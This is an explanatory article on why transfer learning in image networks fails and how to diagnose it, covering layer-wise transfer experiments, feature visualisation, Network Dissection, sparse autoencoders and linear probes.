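# Probing the layers of image networks to find out why transfer learning fails

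## How image networks are reused for new tasks

Transfer learning is reusing a model trained for one task on another. In computer vision, the model is usually an image network, a program that uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the pixels of a picture into a probability for each class on a fixed list. In pretraining, a laboratory trains the network once on a large general collection of labelled pictures, called the source data. The best-known collection is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. Other people then adapt the network to their own labelled images, called the target data, which may show breeds of pet, models of aircraft or kinds of texture.

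Transfer learning often works very well with a few dozen labelled images per class. Sometimes it fails, and low accuracy on the new task is not enough to identify the cause. Finding the cause requires examining the network's intermediate computations.

### Layers, representations and features

A network computes its output in a series of steps called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. In a convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, a layer slides a set of small learned filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The eight-layer network examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) has 96 filters in its first layer, each 7 pixels square. Every layer but the last then sets negative responses to zero, and some layers keep only the largest response in each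 small neighbourhood. Layers near the end replace the sliding filters with units that each take in the previous layer's whole output, and the last layer converts its scores into class probabilities with a function called softmax.

The weights start as arbitrary values, and training adjusts them. For each labelled image, a loss function measures how bad the prediction was. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the training program then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Zeiler and Fergus did this in batches of 128 images, for 70 passes over 1.3 million images, which took around 12 days on one graphics processor (GPU) of the time.

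A layer's representation of an image is the set of numbers the layer produces for it. The shape of the representation changes with depth. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists the shapes for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The input is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. Early blocks of layers produce a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 256 numbers at each, and by the end the grid is 7 by 7 with 2,048 numbers at each position. Averaging over this grid gives the last representation, a single list of 2,048 numbers, which feeds the network's final classifier.

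That classifier is simple. It computes the class probabilities as softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the last representation, so each class's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* plus a constant. The difficult processing must therefore happen in earlier layers. Alain and Bengio point out that the loss directly pushes the last layer to make the classes separable by such weighted sums, and that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. The loss does not reward keeping image properties that the source classes do not require, which matters a good deal when someone reuses *h* for other classes.

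A feature is a property of the image that a unit, or a weighted combination of units (a direction in the representation), responds to. The definition includes combinations because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), raters judged single units and learned combinations of units without knowing which was which. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the combinations easier to interpret in every layer.

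The vision transformer, the other main design, first cuts the image into patches, for instance a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch becomes a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens, however far apart their patches are, and the layer adds the result to each token. A transformer can therefore combine distant parts of an image from the first layer, while a convolutional network combines neighbouring parts first and needs many layers to combine information from the whole image.

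### What the layers respond to

These features are usually described as growing more complex from the lower layers of a convolutional network to the upper ones. The lowest filters respond to an edge at a particular angle or to a blob of colour. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) remark in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that these filters appear so regularly that researchers who don't find them suspect a badly chosen setting or a software bug. The account of the higher layers comes largely from Zeiler and Fergus, who traced strong activations back to the pixels that caused them. They found corners and combinations of edge and colour in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dogs' faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects in varied poses in layer 5. The lower layers settled within a few passes over the data, while the upper ones took 40 to 50.

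One example does not fit the scheme neatly. Nine image patches that strongly activated one layer-5 feature seemed to have little in common, until the tracing showed that the feature responded to the grass in the background and not to the objects in front of it. "Objects" is thus only a rough label for what late layers detect, because they detect whatever helps to distinguish the source classes, which may include background such as grass.

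Transformers broadly follow the same order. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* labelled about 6,600 features by hand, 200 in each layer of three transformers, and again found colours and lines early and objects late. One first-layer feature responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fell inside a single patch. A few layers later, another responded to the foreheads of many different animals. Raters had the most trouble with the middle layers, where features responded to such things as vanishing points or the gap between two objects, so the usual account is least certain for those layers.

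Information that appears in one layer of a network can be lost in later ones. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) fitted simple classifiers and predictors to each layer of a transformer trained to name objects. These recovered the boundaries of objects best at layer 5 and their distance from the camera best at layer 8, but both properties had largely disappeared by the time the representation reached the classification head. The final layer is therefore a poor starting point for a new task that depends on distance.

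### Three ways of reusing a network

The method that needs the least computation is to discard the final classifier, freeze everything below it (leave those weights unchanged), and train a new linear classifier on the last representation. Each target image passes through the network only once. For 100 new classes and a representation of 2,048 numbers, the new classifier has about 205,000 weights, few enough to fit quickly and from few labels. Zeiler and Fergus tried this on Caltech-101, a collection of about 9,000 pictures of objects, after removing the images it shared with their source data. With 30 labelled images per class, the new classifier reached 86.5% accuracy after 17 minutes of training. A network of the same design trained only on the Caltech images reached 46.5%. On PASCAL, whose pictures are full scenes that may contain several objects, the frozen network scored 3.2 percentage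 points below the best method at the time. Zeiler and Fergus suspected this was because the scenes differ from the pictures in the source data.

The second way to reuse a pretrained network is fine-tuning. A new classifier replaces the old one, and training continues from the pretrained weights on the target data, updating some or all of the layers. This takes more computation, because each step runs backwards through the network as well as forwards, and it requires a search for a suitable learning rate. It also risks overfitting, in which a network with many trainable weights memorises a small target set without learning anything that holds for new images.

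The third way is to keep only the design of the network and train it from scratch on the target data.

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) is the broadest of the three comparisons, covering 16 convolutional networks on 12 datasets, or 192 pairings. Fine-tuning beat the frozen network in 179 pairings and beat training from scratch in 189. Its advantage over the frozen network depended on having enough labels. With 47 to 800 labelled images in total, a new classifier on frozen features did as well as fine-tuning or better. Fine-tuning also took less computing than training from scratch. To reach 90% of its best odds of a correct answer, one network needed an average of 26 passes over the target data when fine-tuned and 444, about 17 times as many, when trained from scratch.

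Those figures slightly overstate the benefit of pretraining, because they leave out the work of pretraining the network. They also measure speed, and the gap in final accuracy can be much smaller. On a dataset of 196 car models, Kornblith and colleagues got 93.3% from fine-tuning and 92.7% from training from scratch. On 100 kinds of aircraft, they got 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet has 12,455 car pictures, more than the 8,144 in the car dataset's own training set, so a lack of car pictures cannot explain the small gap. But ImageNet sorts them into only 10 classes, and the researchers' explanation is that a network trained on such coarse labels did not need to distinguish one model of car from another. That fits the remark above about what the loss rewards, though two datasets are weak evidence for it.

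In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), He, Girshick and Dollár compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch on finding and outlining objects in COCO, a collection of some 118,000 images. After a normal training schedule, the network trained from scratch had a detection score of 36.8, against 40.3 for the pretrained one. After three times as much training, it scored 41.3, and the best pretrained run scored 41.1. They interpreted this as evidence that pretraining mostly saved time, since the network trained from scratch first had to learn the edges and textures that the pretrained one already had. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021) reported something similar for vision transformers. Pretraining made training on COCO about four times faster, but networks pretrained in the ordinary way, on ImageNet labels, ended with lower scores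 than networks that started from random weights.

COCO is a large, densely labelled dataset, and few people who reuse a network have anything like it. Training from scratch is seldom practical for the rest, so they usually choose between the first two ways. But the results show that starting from a pretrained network does not always help, even when the target data are ordinary photographs.

### How much transfers from each layer

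Yosinski and colleagues were the first to measure carefully, layer by layer, how well a network's features transfer to a new task. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. Such a network classified 62.5% of new images correctly, choosing among 500 classes. Then they took the first *n* layers of the network trained on A, added randomly initialised layers on top, and trained the result on B. They did this for every *n* from 1 to 7, once with the copied layers frozen and once with them fine-tuned. If the frozen version did as well as a network trained wholly on B, the copied features were general, at least for B. If it did worse, that suggested the features were specific to A.

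As a control, they also copied the first *n* layers from the network trained on B, froze them, and retrained the rest on B. One would expect no loss in performance, because the frozen features were learned on the same task.

The first two layers copied from A transferred almost perfectly. Freezing three layers reduced accuracy slightly, and freezing four to seven reduced it more. The control also lost accuracy, noticeably from layer 3 and most at layers 4 and 5, but not at layers 1 and 2 and hardly at all by layers 6 and 7. Because the control was retrained on the same task, specialisation cannot explain its loss. Yosinski and colleagues attributed it to co-adaptation: neighbouring layers had developed together during the first training, so new upper layers could not relearn a matching solution while the lower ones stayed fixed. When they let the copied layers train as well, the loss in the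 control disappeared.

A network with frozen layers loses accuracy for two reasons. Around layers 3 to 5, most of the loss comes from co-adaptation, because the network is cut between layers that depended on each other. At layers 6 and 7, it comes mainly from features that have become specific to the source classes. Freezing all seven layers and training only the eighth is the first way of reuse described above, a new classifier on the frozen last representation. The control lost almost no accuracy in this case, so poor results from this kind of reuse probably come from specialised features rather than co-adaptation.

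Specialised features also transfer less well when the tasks are further apart. In a second experiment, one half of ImageNet contained man-made things and the other natural ones. With all seven layers frozen, accuracy fell 25% below the baseline, compared with 8% for the random split. Features from the distant task still worked far better than random filters, which reduced accuracy almost to chance when used in three or more layers.

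Fine-tuning unexpectedly improved performance. Networks that started with layers from A and then had all their layers trained on B did better than networks trained on B from the start, by 1.6% on average and by 2.1% when they kept at least five layers from A. The fine-tuned controls had trained just as long without the same gain, so longer training was not the reason.

These results are twelve years old, and the layer numbers apply to one eight-layer design. Each network took nine and a half days to train on a GPU, so there were few repeats. Both halves of the data came from a single collection of photographs, and each target half had hundreds of thousands of labels, while someone reusing a network usually has a few hundred. It would be a mistake to expect the same boundaries in a fifty-layer network or a transformer. The distinction between the two causes remains more useful than the layer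 numbers, because either cause can produce the same drop in accuracy and each needs a different remedy.

A reused network can do badly on a new task for different reasons. For example, the new classifier may rely on the background even though the last representation also holds the features that the task needs. The accuracy of the whole network is not enough to identify which part is at fault. Measuring individual layers can help, for instance with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on one layer's representation while the network stays unchanged.

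## Seeing which features the later layers have learned

If a frozen network does badly on a new task, its late layers may lack the features that the task needs. The most direct check is to look at what the units in those layers respond to. One method needs only a folder of images, while others need pixel-level labels or a second network trained on the first one's activations.

### Collecting the images that activate a unit most

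The easiest method is to run a large set of images through the network, record a unit's activation on each, and view the images with the highest values. In a convolutional layer, a unit is usually one filter. Since a filter produces a grid of activations, the program also records the location of the highest one and crops the image around that location. A person then looks at about ten of these patches and guesses what they have in common.

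Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, paid online workers to guess what the units detected in two networks of the same design. One network had learned to name objects from ImageNet, and the other had learned to name scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, from the Places collection. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a clear meaning, defined as at least 75% of a unit's top images fitting its description. The scene network had more units for whole objects than the ImageNet network, although it had been given no object labels. Detecting stoves and beds helps a network tell a kitchen from a bedroom. The ImageNet network had more units for colours, simple shapes and parts of objects. The choice of source labels therefore affects which features are available for reuse, sometimes in ways that the labels themselves do not suggest.

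*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports human descriptions of units in AlexNet, a 2012 network with eight layers, the first five of them convolutional. Raters wrote a phrase for each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most, and other raters confirmed or rejected the phrase. The table shows the number of units with a confirmed description, by layer and kind of description.

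| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Confirmed description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part of an object | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

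Object units already outnumber every other kind in layer 3, and by layer 5 they make up 114 of the 256 units. Layer 5 still has some units for colour and texture. It also has 62 units, about a quarter, for which the raters confirmed no description.

The weakness of the method is that the patches may share something other than what activated the unit, as they did for the feature that responded to grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus found the grass by running the network in reverse. They set all the activations in the layer to zero except the one they were studying, then passed that one back down. At each layer they put each value back where the maximum had been before pooling, removed negative values, and applied the flipped filters. This produced an image of the structures in the patch that had caused the activation.

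They then checked the tracing by sliding a grey square across the picture and recording the unit's activity at each position. Activity fell sharply when the square covered the traced region, which is good evidence that the region activates the unit. The check also showed that the strongest feature is not always the one the classifier depends on. In one picture, the strongest layer-5 feature responded to lettering on a car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered a wheel.

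### An early repair that began with looking

Zeiler and Fergus also used their pictures to improve a network. They began with a copy of AlexNet whose error was within 0.1% of the published figure, and looked at its first two layers. The first-layer filters responded mostly to very fine or very broad patterns. The second layer showed aliasing, which means false patterns that come from sampling an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the stride of 4, meaning that the filter moved 4 pixels at a time.

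They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 pixels square to 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. A few of these filters had also developed much larger weights than the rest during training, so they scaled down any filter whose weights exceeded a fixed magnitude. The new first layer had more distinct filters and fewer that did nothing, and the aliasing in the second layer disappeared. On the ImageNet validation images, the network's first guess was wrong 38.4% of the time, down from 40.5%, and its five best guesses all missed the correct class 16.5% of the time, down from 18.1%.

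Looking at features succeeded here, although the comparison is not entirely clean. The new network also had denser connections in layers 3 to 5, and Zeiler and Fergus give no figures for each change alone. The fault was also easy to see, because first-layer filters are small pictures and one can recognise a dead or duplicated filter without knowing what the network is for. There is no comparable standard for how a unit in the last convolutional layer should look. The repair also required training again from the beginning, so someone who finds such a fault in a downloaded pretrained network would do better to download a different one.

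### Synthesising an image that maximises the activation

Photographs contain many things at once, so even a good set of top images leaves some doubt about which of them matters. Activation maximisation avoids this by constructing an image for the unit. It looks for

*x*\* = argmax over *x* of [ *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) ],

where *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation on the image *x*, *R*(*x*) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The search usually starts from random noise. The program then adjusts the pixels by the procedure that training uses for weights, but it moves them in the direction that raises the objective and leaves the weights fixed.

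Without the penalty, the search tends to find images that activate the unit strongly but nobody can recognise. Suppose λ is 0.1. An image with an activation of 40 and a penalty of 350 scores 40 − 35 = 5, while one with an activation of 25 and a penalty of 50 scores 25 − 5 = 20. The search selects the second image, although it activates the unit less.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to networks trained on ImageNet, which they believed no one had done before, and penalised large pixel values. Earlier images were hard to recognise, so *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added further constraints, such as blurring the image during the search. The images were much clearer by 2017, when Olah and Schubert argued in *Feature Visualization* that the remaining defects often came from optimisation problems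 that standard techniques could solve.

Zeiler and Fergus had also objected that a single best image does not show how much variation the unit tolerates, a problem that better optimisation does not solve. If the synthetic image shows a dog's face from the front, for example, we cannot tell whether the unit also responds to a dog's face in profile.

The most thorough criticism comes from Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first showed that someone with access to a network can make its synthetic images show anything. They took a unit in the last layer that responded to feathers and built a small circuit around it. The circuit included a classifier that distinguished photographs from the images that arise during activation maximisation, which is easy because the search starts from noise. The circuit passed on the feather signal if the input was a photograph,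 and the signal of another unit, such as one for doughnuts, if it was synthetic. The unit therefore worked normally on photographs, but visualising it produced a doughnut. With such a circuit on every unit in the last layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method needed no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stayed inactive at the activation levels photographs produce and overrode the original units at higher levels. The synthetic images for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 were then nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

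Deliberate manipulation mainly concerns outside auditors, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that it may be rare. Their next experiment, on an unaltered network, matters more to someone reusing one. They synthesised an image for each class in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network also called Inception-V1, and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of two different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a synthetic cat image and a photograph of a cat produced activations about as different as those from photographs of a cat and a pizza. The similarity rose in the last third.

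They also proved a limit on how well one can predict a unit's activation on a new image from the images that give the unit its maximum and minimum activation. If nothing else is known about the unit, no method can guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint between those two values, which may be wrong by half the range. The same holds if one knows that the unit is part of a neural network, or even that its activation always rises as the inputs rise.

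The theorem establishes that for any unit there could be another with the same extremes and very different behaviour in between, but not that the units of trained networks commonly differ in this way. The experiment on GoogLeNet covered only the class units of one network and one way of making the images. Its result was also better in the later layers, which matter most here, though Geirhos and colleagues warn that similar activations can arise by different routes. They advise using synthetic images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always looking at real images as well, though they note that someone can manipulate a collection of top images too. Olah and Schubert's point about optimisation does not answer the theorem, because a better search only finds the same peak more accurately. For a reused network, it is sensible to treat a synthetic image as a suggestion and then check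 whether photographs of the suggested thing activate the unit.

### Scoring a unit against labelled concepts

Both methods so far depend on a person's judgement of a few pictures. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced that judgement with a score. They assembled a set of images called Broden, most of which people had labelled pixel by pixel. The labels cover 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours.

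For each unit, the program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. It enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the region above that level. Then it compares this region with the pixels labelled as each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the total number of pixels in both regions across all the images, divided by the total number in at least one of them.

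Suppose a dog covers 60 pixels of an image, the unit's region covers 40, and they share 20. The union is 60 + 40 − 20 = 80 pixels, so the IoU is 20/80 = 0.25. If the unit also marks 10 pixels in a second image that contains no dog, the union grows to 90 and the score falls to 0.22. The unit receives the label of its best-scoring concept and counts as a detector for that concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

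That threshold is low. A unit that marks 100 pixels, of which only 10 lie on a concept covering 160, has an IoU of 10/250, or exactly 0.04. But IoU is also limited when the concept is much larger than the area the unit marks. If a unit marks 0.5% of the total area of a set of images and the concept fills 5%, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even if every marked pixel is correct. A modest score can therefore come from a poor detector or from a precise one that marks only a small part of the concept.

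Raters compared the automatic labels with the units' top patches and accepted 71% of the labels in AlexNet's layer 5, but only 37% in layer 1. They accepted 91% of human-written descriptions in layer 5 and 82% in layer 1. The method is thus most reliable in the later layers, although it is still worse than a person there.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a later version of the method to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. Detectors for parts were most varied in this earlier layer, while detectors for whole objects were most varied in the last. The earlier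 layer's features might work better for a new task that depends on parts, such as telling birds apart by their beaks, though the difference between 25 and 22 parts is small.

One unit in the last convolutional layer responded to aeroplanes, with an IoU of 0.09. The training labels included airfields and runways but no aeroplanes. To test the unit on other data, Bau and colleagues used it alone to separate ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the rest. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on aeroplanes and on everything else, was 85.6%.

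*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) disputes the word "detector". It examines the units with the highest IoU for buses in three networks, including a VGG-16 trained on scenes. None reached a precision of 0.75, the proportion of top images that Zhou and colleagues had required, and the lowest precision was 0. This is compatible with the aeroplane result. If that unit was equally accurate on aeroplanes and on other things, about 14% of the other images also passed its threshold. Aeroplanes make up 2 of the 1,000 classes, so only about one in 85 of the images that passed would have shown an aeroplane. The unit carries information about aeroplanes, but its activation doesn't reliably mean that an aeroplane is present.

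A unit's label also depends on the activation level chosen. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* describes one unit that responded to paintings and another to horses. When the researchers lowered the level so that weaker activations counted, both units responded to brown. A new classifier built on these units receives their weak activations as well as their strong ones, so for many target images the two units may mostly measure how brown the picture is.

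The method cannot find a concept that is missing from the labelled set, and Bau and colleagues (2017) give the corner of a room as an example. It also misses any concept that several units represent jointly. To test how much this matters, they replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's layer 5 with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation, which loses no information. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so single units are evidently much easier to name than random directions in the representation. But a layer can hold everything a task needs even if few of its units can be named. When the researchers retrained the network's upper layers on the rotated representation, it reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation.

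The number of object detectors in a network is a rough guide to how well it will transfer. Among the networks that Bau and colleagues compared, those with more object detectors tended to do better on a new task, recognising 40 kinds of human action. The best was a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, though the same design trained on scenes had more object detectors. The researchers suspected that what mattered was whether the detectors suited the task. The source task can also leave gaps in what a network detects. A network trained to colour grey pictures had almost no units for colour, because it had never received a coloured image as input.

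### Units with several meanings, and sparse autoencoders

Network Dissection keeps only the best label for each unit, which hides any others. In GoogLeNet, one unit responded to both horses and dogs, and another responded to both white ellipsoids and jets. The first could be a detector for four-legged animals in general, but the second is harder to explain as a single concept. Researchers call such units polysemantic. If a new classifier uses the second unit to recognise aircraft, a white oval object will also raise the aircraft score unless other units offset it.

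Late layers contain many units that raters cannot describe. The usual explanation, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) sets out, is superposition, though this is still a hypothesis. On this account, a layer with *D* units may need to represent *M* features, where *M* is much larger than *D*. There are too few units for each feature to have its own, so each feature is a direction across several units, and each unit takes part in several features. The same layer can also contain units with one meaning, which may represent the most important or frequent features.

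A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover the separate features. It takes a representation *x* and computes a much longer list of numbers, *f*(*x*) = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. From this list it rebuilds the original as *x̂* = *W*₂*f*(*x*) + *b*₂. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*(*x*)‖₁,

where the first term is the error of the reconstruction and the second is the sum of the entries in the long list, multiplied by a constant. The second term makes every active entry costly, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each representation from a few entries. An entry then tends to stand for something that recurs across images. Each entry has its own column of *W*₂, which is a direction in the original representation. Some versions drop the second term and simply keep the *K* largest entries.

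Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one on a vision transformer's activations for randomly chosen image patches, after subtracting the average activation and scaling each activation vector to the same length. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) does much the same for CLIP, a pair of transformers that represent images and text in a way that lets them be compared. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the class name whose representation is most similar to the picture's. Lim and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 49,152 entries on the output of the eleventh of the image transformer's twelve layers, which has 768 numbers for each patch.

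People still have to look at an entry's top images to learn what it means. But entries are often more specific than units, and because the autoencoder runs on every patch, it also shows where in the picture a feature is. In two pictures of hens in different settings, Lim and colleagues found one feature for the hen in both, and others, such as "yellow" and "net", that were active in only one. Another feature responded to the printed word "MILK". The researchers could not identify a meaning for many entries that were rarely and weakly active.

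The autoencoder's reconstruction is also incomplete. When Lim and colleagues replaced CLIP's representation with the reconstruction, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.3% to 64.8%. The autoencoder therefore misses some of what CLIP uses, so the layer may contain features that don't appear among the autoencoder's entries.

Most of the early work on sparse autoencoders used language models, and those results may overstate how well the method separates visual features. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) scores a feature by collecting the images that activate it and using a separate network to calculate how similar they are. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) compared images and text within models that handle both. In layer 15, the score for single meaning was 0.869 for text and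 0.492 for images. The paper explains that a word is already a separate unit, while a patch is an arbitrary square from a continuous picture, and nothing in an ordinary autoencoder's training encourages it to treat neighbouring patches of one object alike. It proposes adding a training term that favours features covering connected regions.

Top images show only what tends to occur together with an autoencoder feature, the same weakness they have for units. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead feeds a blank white image to a vision network connected to a language model, switches on one feature artificially, and asks the language model what it sees. Because the image is blank, the answer must come from the feature, not from the background of a photograph. The answer is still the language model's interpretation, and a network without a language model attached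 would need another way to read out the result.

### Features before and after adaptation to a new task

Adapting a network to a new task can create new features or make better use of old ones. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* tracked the 256 units in AlexNet's layer 5 while the whole network was fine-tuned from ImageNet to scenes. Afterward, 139 units (54%) had kept their labels. One unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls, and two other dog units changed to horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. After fine-tuning from scenes to ImageNet, 135 units had kept their labels.

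Most of the new labels were related to the old ones. Of the 117 units with a new label, 47 responded to a similar shape, 31 to a similar texture, 18 to similar colours and 13 to a similar kind of object, while 8 had no clear connection. Fine-tuning apparently adjusted existing features more often than it replaced them. The 54% figure is probably imprecise, because when a unit has two meanings, a small shift in the balance between them can change its best label.

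Lim and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to make the comparison on 11 tasks. They adapted CLIP with MaPLe, which leaves all of CLIP's weights frozen. It adds a few trainable tokens to the input and the first layers of both transformers, and trains them on a few labelled images from half of the classes. For each of these classes, they counted the features that were strongly active before adaptation, after it, or both. The table shows the averages per class for four of the tasks.

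| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Strong both times | Newly strong | No longer strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 92.6% | 97.5% | 11.3 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.9 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.9 | 4.1 | 0.5 |

On flowers, adaptation raised accuracy by almost 32 points but hardly changed the strong features. CLIP already had features that distinguished the flowers, and adaptation connected them to the right names. To test this, Lim and colleagues kept only the most active features for each class, and the adapted model classified better than the original with the same number of features. On EuroSAT, whose satellite images differ more from ordinary photographs, about four of the eleven strong features per class were new.

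Accuracy on the classes not used in adaptation rose on 7 of the 11 tasks, by at most 4 percentage points, and fell on the other four. It fell from 62.4% to 55.8% on EuroSAT and from 69.3% to 68.4% on the flowers task.

These results suggest that on most of the tasks the original features were sufficient but the model used them badly. They do not show that fine-tuning works the same way. With the weights frozen, the added tokens can only influence which existing features become active, so a large overlap was likely from the start. Lim and colleagues chose this kind of adaptation partly so that one autoencoder would work for both models. Fine-tuning changes the representation, so an autoencoder trained on the old one may no longer fit. Even so, *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as particularly useful for following features from one stage of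 training to another.

### What a plausible feature justifies

A network with a unit that responds to flowers may not have learned about flowers, because some selectivity comes from the network's design and from chance. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that networks with random weights contained units selective for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. One of these classes was the gazania, a flower, and the units for it responded much less when the pictures were scrambled. Before crediting pretraining with a feature, it helps to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and see how many equally convincing units turn up.

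A convincing set of top images justifies the limited claim that the unit or direction responds strongly to a certain kind of thing in images like those searched. The search usually covers source data, and the target images may look quite different. Collecting top images from the target data as well takes little extra work. When Lim and colleagues did this, their features picked out the same concept in other datasets that contained it. Where a dataset did not contain the concept, the activations were low or the top images made no sense. Weak activations on images that clearly show the concept would suggest that the feature has not transferred.

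Testing whether the network also relies on the feature requires an intervention. Bau and colleagues (2020) switched off the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. These units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and without them accuracy on that class fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Even a feature the network relies on may be a poor guide to the label, since a ski resort can be photographed in summer, without snow.

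Failing to find a feature is even weaker evidence. The rotated version of AlexNet lost most of its nameable units but remained almost as useful, because a weighted sum can recover a property that is spread over many units. So the last representation may still separate birds by their beaks even if nobody can find a unit for beaks. Training a linear classifier on the representation tests this directly.

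## Fitting a linear probe to every layer

A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer's representation is enough to predict a label. Fitting a separate probe to each layer and plotting accuracy by depth shows where the label becomes easy to predict, and whether later layers make it harder again. Zeiler and Fergus had already trained classifiers on frozen features, mainly to see how well the features worked on new datasets. Alain and Bengio turned the technique into a way of measuring each layer.

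### Choosing the labels and dividing the images

The labels determine what the probe measures. Alain and Bengio used the classes from the network's own training, but they point out that any other labels would work. For a failed transfer, the target classes are the obvious choice. More specific labels can help narrow down the fault. If a network confuses species of bird, probes for beak shape would test whether that property is easy to predict from any layer, and probes for water or woodland would do the same for the background. Each new set of labels requires only new probes, because the activations stay the same.

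It is best to divide the labelled images into three parts at the start: training images for fitting the probe's weights, validation images for choosing between settings and layers, and test images for measuring the final accuracy. Near-copies, such as successive frames from one camera, belong in the same part. Otherwise the probe can score well on the test images by recognising a scene from the training images.

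The split between training and test images should also be the same for every layer. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted nearly 90,000 probes to image networks in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. When a dataset had no standard split, they made a fixed one so that no test image could end up among the training images.

### Running the images through the network once

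Because the network is frozen, one pass per image is enough for all the probes. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but could read stored activations for 6,000 images a second from disk. If a probe needs 50 passes over 10,000 images, running the network every time would take 83 minutes, while running it once and then reading from disk would take about three.

The images need the same preparation as in pretraining. Odonnat and colleagues resized and cropped theirs to 224 by 224 pixels and adjusted the colours using the ImageNet averages. They left out the random crops and flips that are common in training, because their method fits each probe to a single stored version of every image. The network should also be in evaluation mode, because in training mode some layers make an image's activations depend on the other images in the batch.

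Storing the activations can be a problem. A transformer with 12 layers, 196 patches and 768 numbers per patch produces about 361 gigabytes of activations for 50,000 images. Averaging over the patches before saving reduces this to 1.8 gigabytes. Odonnat and colleagues averaged first and wrote each batch straight to disk, which let them probe networks with up to 7 billion weights.

### Making a layer small enough to probe

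Averaging also makes the probe much smaller. The output of an early block of ResNet-50 is 28 × 28 × 256 = 200,704 numbers per image. A probe needs one weight per number for each class, so with 1,000 classes it would have about 200 million weights, nearly eight times as many as ResNet-50. Averaging each of the 256 channels over the 28 × 28 positions reduces the probe to 256,000 weights.

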